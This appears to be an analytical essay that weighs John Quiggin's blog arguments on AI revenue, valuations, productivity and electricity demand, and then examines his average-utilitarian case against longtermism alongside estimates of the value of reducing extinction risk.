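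Sales grew much faster than he expected. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July, a month after Quiggin's post. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Less than two years earlier, Crooked Timber's *AI won’t use as much electricity as we are told* (2024) had put OpenAI's sales at around $3 billion a year and wrongly judged that the boom was likely "already reaching a plateau".

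Commenters on the June post had pointed out things Quiggin was missing. Hewitt wrote that agents can start other agents and run for days, so demand depends only on the user's budget. Kenny Easwaran said that Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly even though companies had dropped tokenmaxxing. Quiggin replied to Hewitt that people can check an ordinary chatbot as they go, but "with agents, the errors just propagate". Another reader, marcel proust, said his grown-up children handle this by spending several minutes out of every twenty reviewing the work of Claude, Anthropic's model. Alex SL was not persuaded and said he would get frustrated and do the job himself in twenty minutes.

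Revenue isn't profit, however, and the share prices have grown too. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. On Quiggin's assumptions, justifying that value requires about $175 billion in annual sales, well above what the two firms had together in July. A reader called Trader Joe had objected that the companies expect to keep closer to 50 cents of each dollar, which would lower the requirement to about $105 billion. So "no way" was too strong, but it is unclear whether Anthropic can justify its price.

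The stock market hasn't settled the question. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), published four days after the listing, called several weeks of falling AI shares "a good beginning". Anthropic's shares dropped below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). In *One big grift*, a 2026 post about SpaceX's stock market listing, Quiggin argued that financial markets have given up trying to value companies accurately, though he allowed that AI's future was unclear enough "to make a case" for high valuations. If he's right about markets, neither Anthropic's share price nor a crash would be good evidence about whether he's right about AI.

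A crash could still do a lot of damage. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others. This supports Quiggin's worry about the effects of a collapse, but doesn't show that a collapse is more likely.

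His doubts about productivity have held up better. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Firms may pay for AI for a while because it produces more code, but eventually they'll want more products to sell. In a comment on his June post, Quiggin forecast that AI would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, comparable to earlier advances such as personal computers and the internet. That would be a substantial gain, since after twenty years workers would produce about 22 per cent more per hour than they otherwise would have.

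He has also become less sure that the boom will fail. In his column of 15 November, he wrote that it was "entirely possible" that LLMs would become like email, essential to many people but not a source of profit. Two weeks later, he wrote that demand was growing fast as computing got cheaper, and asked whether demand would grow fast enough. He still leaned towards expecting heavy losses, linking to a chart of flattening spending on AI use, but he no longer presented them as certain.

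### Electricity

In April 2025, Quiggin thought the end of the boom was already putting an end to forecasts of soaring electricity demand from data centers. An earlier failed forecast gives his view some support. In 1999, Forbes ran an article claiming that personal computers would use half of America's electricity within a decade, but they came nowhere near it.

Quiggin based his June 2026 estimate of AI's electricity use on OpenAI's accounts. The company spent about $8 billion on answering queries in 2025. If a quarter of that went on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, OpenAI bought 20 terawatt-hours (TWh), which is 0.5 per cent of US demand and the yearly output of about two large power stations. He doubled this to cover the rest of the industry. Using an official growth forecast of 15 per cent a year, he expected AI's share of US demand to reach about 2 per cent by 2030.

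Alex SL objected that this left out the electricity for training. Quiggin replied that the training budget was for building bigger systems, and that updating an existing model only required a web crawl. Alex SL was right to reject this, because text that a model looks up is gone when the user starts a new session, and changing what the model itself has learned takes more training. AI companies therefore have to keep paying for some training to stay in business, so their electricity use will be higher than Quiggin estimated and their profits lower.

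Quiggin then calculated that the industry would have to grow about fiftyfold to justify its share prices, and that this would require extra electricity equal to half of current US demand. He called this "utterly impossible", but he seems to have made a mistake. The fiftyfold figure starts from OpenAI's costs alone, and 50 times OpenAI's 20 TWh is 1,000 TWh, a quarter of US demand. If firms kept 50 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 30, they could make the same profit with less than half the spending, and the extra electricity would fall to about 11 per cent of US demand. That's still enormous, but official forecasters consider similar figures. Bad Habitus' *The AI Stranded Asset Problem* cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

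So far demand has kept rising. One reader quoted an industry body's figure of 6 per cent for May 2026, although another found its number for Germany implausible. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *AI Is Power-Hungry* that retail electricity prices had risen at a 9 per cent annual rate over six months, four times as fast as consumer prices overall, and that utilities were passing the cost of capacity for data centers on to ordinary customers. Quiggin was wrong that the forecasts were already failing in 2025. His estimate for AI alone could still be about right, since data centers are also used for many other things.

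### Unprofitable and still dangerous

If Quiggin is right about copying, AI could be harder to control. Within a year or so, cheap copies will be able to do whatever the leading models can do today, including anything dangerous. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back. Copying also makes liability, his remedy after the Medicare breach, less effective. Quiggin says he would run a free model at home if prices rose enough. If somebody harms others with such a model, the victims may find that the user has no money and the developer is in another country.

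A collapse in investment would probably reduce the danger by slowing the development of more powerful systems, but the existing models and the knowledge of how to build them would remain. In October, Quiggin wrote that such a slowdown would be good for both the environment and the economy.

He also expects losses because agents' errors propagate, and this reason is more relevant to existential risk. An agent that can't reliably finish a long task would also struggle to carry out a long plan against humanity. That is less reassuring if agents become reliable, and even an unreliable agent can cause accidents.

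Quiggin seems to treat the two questions separately. In his 2024 post on electricity, he thought it highly likely that the AI boom would reach a plateau sooner or later. But he also wrote that "no one can tell whether an AI apocalypse is on the way", and suggested that people worry about an electricity crisis partly because it's much easier to understand.

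## Why does he reject longtermism, and does the case against extinction need it?

How bad human extinction would be depends partly on whether you count the people who would never be born. If humanity could otherwise last for millions of years, those people would vastly outnumber the 8 billion or so alive now. Many longtermists count them and conclude that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous amount, which Quiggin thinks is a mistake.

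Quiggin explains why he rejects longtermism in two Crooked Timber posts, *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (John Q, 2023) and *Utilitarianism* (John Q, 2026). Both are about population policy, particularly whether governments should push people to have more children, and neither discusses AI.

### Total or average

Total utilitarians think the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, counting people whom our choices bring into existence. Average utilitarians think it has the highest wellbeing per person. They disagree about which of these worlds is better:

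| | People | Wellbeing of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller world | 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 10 |
| Larger world | 100 billion | 2 | 200 billion | 2 |

The larger world has twice the total and a fifth of the average. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the result that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one. Quiggin thinks longtermists take this to its logical limit, and that their primary goal must be to produce as many descendants as possible so long as the total rises. But Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about making sure future people exist.

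Quiggin starts by treating utilitarianism as a guide to public policy, not to individual behavior. He sees utility as a construct for comparing ways of allocating resources, not as a quantity in people's heads that someone could measure and add up. On this view, saying that a poor person gets more utility from $100 than a rich one just means that the money does more good if it goes to the poor person.

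He then considers a family deciding whether to have another child. If they have the child, it counts equally with everyone else, but Quiggin finds it "nonsensical" to give any weight to a child who doesn't exist. So if everyone in the family would be better off without another child, the parents shouldn't have one. He applies the same reasoning to countries and concludes that the best social order is the one with the highest average wellbeing.

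He also uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment associated with John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which you choose a society without knowing which of its members you will be. With an equal chance of being anyone, you would expect wellbeing of 10 in the smaller world and 2 in the larger one, so you would choose the smaller world, which has the higher average. This assumes you are certain to exist. If you could instead be any of 100 billion possible people, you would have a one in ten chance of existing in the smaller world, and your expected wellbeing there would be 1, if never existing counts as zero. In the larger world you would still expect 2, so you would choose that one, which has the higher total. Quiggin rejects this version because the set of possible people is infinite. A total utilitarian could reply that guaranteeing the chooser's existence excludes possible people who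 never exist, when the dispute is about whether they should count.

Parfit objected that averaging would rank a world with one person whose life is slightly better above a world with any number of people with very good lives. Quiggin answers that no such world could exist, because humans are social animals and live badly alone. He thinks the world's population could fall from billions to hundreds of millions while living standards rise. Below about 100 million, an estimate he takes from the writer Charlie Stross, a modern civilization might become impossible to sustain, and people might then need encouragement to have more children.

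That deals with the solitary person, but not with a world where everyone is suffering at a wellbeing of −10. Adding people who suffer at −9 would raise the average, and it's hard to see how that could be an improvement.

Average utilitarianism also takes hypothetical people into account. Suppose a child would be happy, but slightly less happy than average, and the birth would affect nobody else. An average utilitarian has to count that birth as a loss. In an essay defending Sidgwick against Quiggin's 2026 post, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell pointed out that the birth counts as a gain if the child would be happier than average, so possible people do matter on this view.

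### What went wrong with Sidgwick

Quiggin blames the total view on Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher who published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874. Sidgwick wrote that the ideal population is the one where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, not the one with the highest average happiness. Earlier utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, had favored limiting population. One of them, Francis Place, took serious legal risks in the 1820s to tell people about contraception.

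Chappell replied that Bentham and Mill had probably never considered the question, which is different from deciding that possible people don't count. Their support for smaller families doesn't settle it, because they believed that unlimited growth would reduce most people to subsistence, and a total utilitarian who believed that could want smaller families too. In the 2023 thread, a reader called MisterMr gave an example in which one person would have wellbeing of 19, two would have 18 each, and so on, so that *n* people have a total of *n* × (20 − *n*). The total is highest at ten people, and every birth after that makes things worse even by Sidgwick's standard. Another reader, Tim Sommers, answered that Parfit needs only one conceivable case where the larger, unhappier world has the higher total. Sommers is right about the philosophy, but MisterMr's example shows that total utilitarians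 needn't want endless growth on a finite planet.

The Sidgwick post originally included another quotation. When a reader asked for its source, Quiggin couldn't find it. He deleted the quotation, saying he assumed it was "some kind of AI confabulation" that he had failed to catch.

### Future people still count

Quiggin gives future people more weight than many economists do. Economists often apply a "pure rate of time preference", which treats wellbeing as less valuable simply because it comes later. In *Equity between overlapping generations* (Quiggin, 2008), he calculated that at the common rate of 3 per cent a year, saving one life today would justify a policy certain to cause 15 deaths a century from now.

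He had already argued against this in a blog post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007), and again in *“Future generations” are already here* (John Q, 2012). He argues that because generations overlap, nobody can favor the present over the future without also favoring some living people over others. With 25 years between generations, a 3 per cent discount rate makes the lifetime wellbeing of people over 50 count twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive together.

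The formal proof extends this to people who never meet. Suppose Ann lives in periods 1 and 2, and Ben lives in periods 2 and 3.

1. A unit of wellbeing for Ben in period 3 is worth as much as one in period 2, because what matters is how well his whole life goes.
2. A unit for Ben in period 2 is worth as much as one for Ann in period 2, because both are alive and count equally.
3. A unit for Ann in period 2 is worth as much as one in period 1, because her whole life matters too.

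So a unit in period 3 is worth as much as a unit in period 1, and the same reasoning extends to later periods for as long as generations overlap. People may still prefer to enjoy things while they are young. That preference could justify moving resources from the old to the young, but not from later generations to earlier ones.

Chris Bertram, a philosopher who also writes for Crooked Timber, agreed with Quiggin's conclusion but noticed that his argument relies on valuing whole lives. Someone who values each stage of a life separately can consistently treat everyone alive today equally, and everyone alive next year equally but a little less. Quiggin conceded that his argument fails if people regard their future selves as different people. He thought the issue depended on how people actually see themselves, while Bertram thought popular opinion couldn't settle what a person is.

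The proof also takes the number of generations as given. With a fixed number of people, the highest total is also the highest average, so the proof doesn't conflict with Quiggin's later posts. But because the number of generations is fixed, the proof can't be used to judge how bad it would be for them to stop.

In the same thread, Quiggin did allow for catastrophe. The economist Nicholas Stern had used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year in his review of climate policy. Quiggin interpreted this as the chance of an event that would make today's climate spending irrelevant, such as a nuclear cataclysm or a technology that solves the problem almost for free. That chance adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century. He used it to give distant benefits slightly less weight, which takes the risk as given and leaves open how much to spend on reducing it.

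### Who counts as hypothetical?

Bertram's objections to the later posts were more serious. In 2023, he objected that by referring to resources in "a community", Quiggin set a boundary that utilitarians shouldn't accept. He argued that a policy that helps Americans but harms Bangladeshis is bad even if only Americans belong to the community. Quiggin's post had already said that everyone counts wherever they live, and he replied that he wanted to exclude only people who won't exist. When Bertram raised the issue again in 2026, Quiggin said that Sidgwick had avoided it by discussing individual ethics, and had analysed taxation entirely in national terms. Quiggin could drop the word "community" without weakening his argument much.

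Bertram's other objection was the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, someone else would have been born. Major policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, two different climate policies might lead to two completely different sets of people. Bertram concluded that there is no clear line between the children who will actually be born and hypothetical additional people, because the choice of policy determines who is born.

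Quiggin answered that potential parents should compare the family they would have with a possible child to the family they would have without it, counting the child only in the first. In reply to Chappell, he added that parents can reasonably wish they had planned fewer children without regretting any of the ones they have.

This works better than it may seem to. Suppose one policy leads to a billion people with wellbeing of 4, and another leads to a billion different people with wellbeing of 8. Quiggin can compare the averages and choose the second without knowing who anyone is. But that comparison uses only the averages and doesn't rely on the distinction between actual and hypothetical people, so he is left defending average utilitarianism, with the problems described above.

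Other readers objected that his view wasn't utilitarianism, since Bentham thought utility could be measured and many utilitarians do offer a theory of individual ethics. Quiggin said he probably shouldn't have made claims about definitions, and in 2026 he admitted that the individual reading was the most common one. But he still held that averaging utility makes sense for public policy and totalling it doesn't. Fergus, who commented in 2023, argued that the dispute wasn't only about definitions, because assuming that the question is how to distribute resources among the members of a society already excludes people who might never join it.

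In 2026, Bertram accused Quiggin of rescuing utilitarianism with "ad hoc jiggery pokery". Bertram thought Sidgwick and Parfit had been brave enough to follow the argument to its absurd conclusions, which he saw as a reason to abandon utilitarianism. Quiggin replied that Parfit's result is best read as an impossibility theorem, like Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

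The example above shows what he means if we start with the smaller world of 10 billion people at 10 and add 90 billion people at 1.

- Nobody is worse off and the new people have lives worth living, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. The total is now 190 billion and the average is 1.9.
- Now give all 100 billion people wellbeing of 2. The total, the average and equality all go up, so this seems better.
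- If the second step is an improvement and the first did no harm, the larger world must be at least as good as the smaller one we started with.

Each step looks reasonable, but together they lead to the repugnant conclusion. An average utilitarian avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first step. Quiggin concludes more generally that nobody will find an ethical theory with sound axioms and tight logic that applies to every imaginable case. He would therefore limit utilitarianism to the choices that families and governments really face.

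An impossibility theorem shows that we must give up at least one of its assumptions, but not which, so it doesn't prove that Sidgwick was wrong. Limiting the theory to real choices won't exclude extinction, because governments already make decisions that affect the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

One can also avoid the repugnant conclusion without averaging. Chappell suggested in the 2026 thread that some lives might be neither good enough nor bad enough to make the world better or worse. A simplified version of this view subtracts a fixed amount, say 3, from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. The smaller world then scores 10 billion × 7, or 70 billion, and the larger one scores 100 billion × −1, or −100 billion. The smaller world is better on this view, but a future full of very good lives is still enormously valuable. So someone can reject the repugnant conclusion,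 as Quiggin does, and still be a longtermist.

### What extinction would cost

Quiggin's approach gives strange answers about extinction. A reader called engels asked how an average utilitarian would score a world with no people, where the average is zero divided by zero. Averaging over everyone who ever lives would avoid this problem, but it would make extinction good if future people would have been less happy than that average, and bad if they would have been happier.

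Suppose everyone freely chose not to have children, and the last generation lived slightly better for it. By Quiggin's reasoning about families, that would be the right choice. Chappell found it hard to imagine Bentham or Mill approving. Quiggin could reply that the last generation would live badly, with no younger people to look after them, but then extinction would be bad only because it harmed the last people.

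Quiggin's argument against longtermism has little bearing on an AI catastrophe, which would kill people who are already alive. If 8 billion people are at risk, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a thousand saves 8 million lives in expectation, and his argument doesn't reduce that number. He doesn't make this calculation in his posts on longtermism, though it fits his 2005 remark about planning for small probabilities.

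Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They propose that the US spend about $400 billion over ten years on measures such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, reducing nuclear risk and funding AI safety research. They think this would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

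US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it at 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Agencies justify such rates partly by pure time preference, which Quiggin rejects. At 2 per cent, the benefit would be about $1.04 trillion.

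The weakest number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Most of the money would also go on pandemics, so the overall result is weak evidence about AI. But they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and on their assumptions that spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. For someone who put the risk from AI at just one in a thousand over the decade, that means removing about 1.5 per cent of it. So even a skeptic who rejects longtermism can't reject the spending without arguing that the risk is tiny or that the research wouldn't work.

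Longtermism still affects how much we should sacrifice to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think a government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad would have reason to cut pensions and medical care, and to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They expect voters to reject this, which is one reason they prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Future people also matter when comparing extinction with other disasters. Killing everyone is about 1 per cent worse than killing 99 per cent of people if only the living count, but if future people count too, the last 1 per cent may matter more than all the rest, because they could rebuild.

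### Doubts about the astronomical figures

Someone can reject Quiggin's ethics and still doubt the largest estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts a broadly total view but finds these estimates inflated. His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years, cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be worth 10 trillion.

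Thorstad objects that this assumes humanity will survive every later danger. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, we would need to cut the risk to about two in a million per century and keep it there. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, and people alive today have little control over the risk a million years from now.

Surviving this century is worth less if later centuries are also dangerous. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more. With 10 billion people alive at a time, cutting this century's risk by one in a thousand then adds about 5 billion years of life, or 50 million lives of a hundred years each. That is only about six times the 8 million lives the cut would be expected to save among people alive now. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the same cut adds a billion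 lives.

Thorstad's third criticism is that these estimates ignore population change. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the world's population will fall well below a billion, which is roughly the future Quiggin hopes for.

The astronomical figures could still be right if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall very low and stay there. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside.
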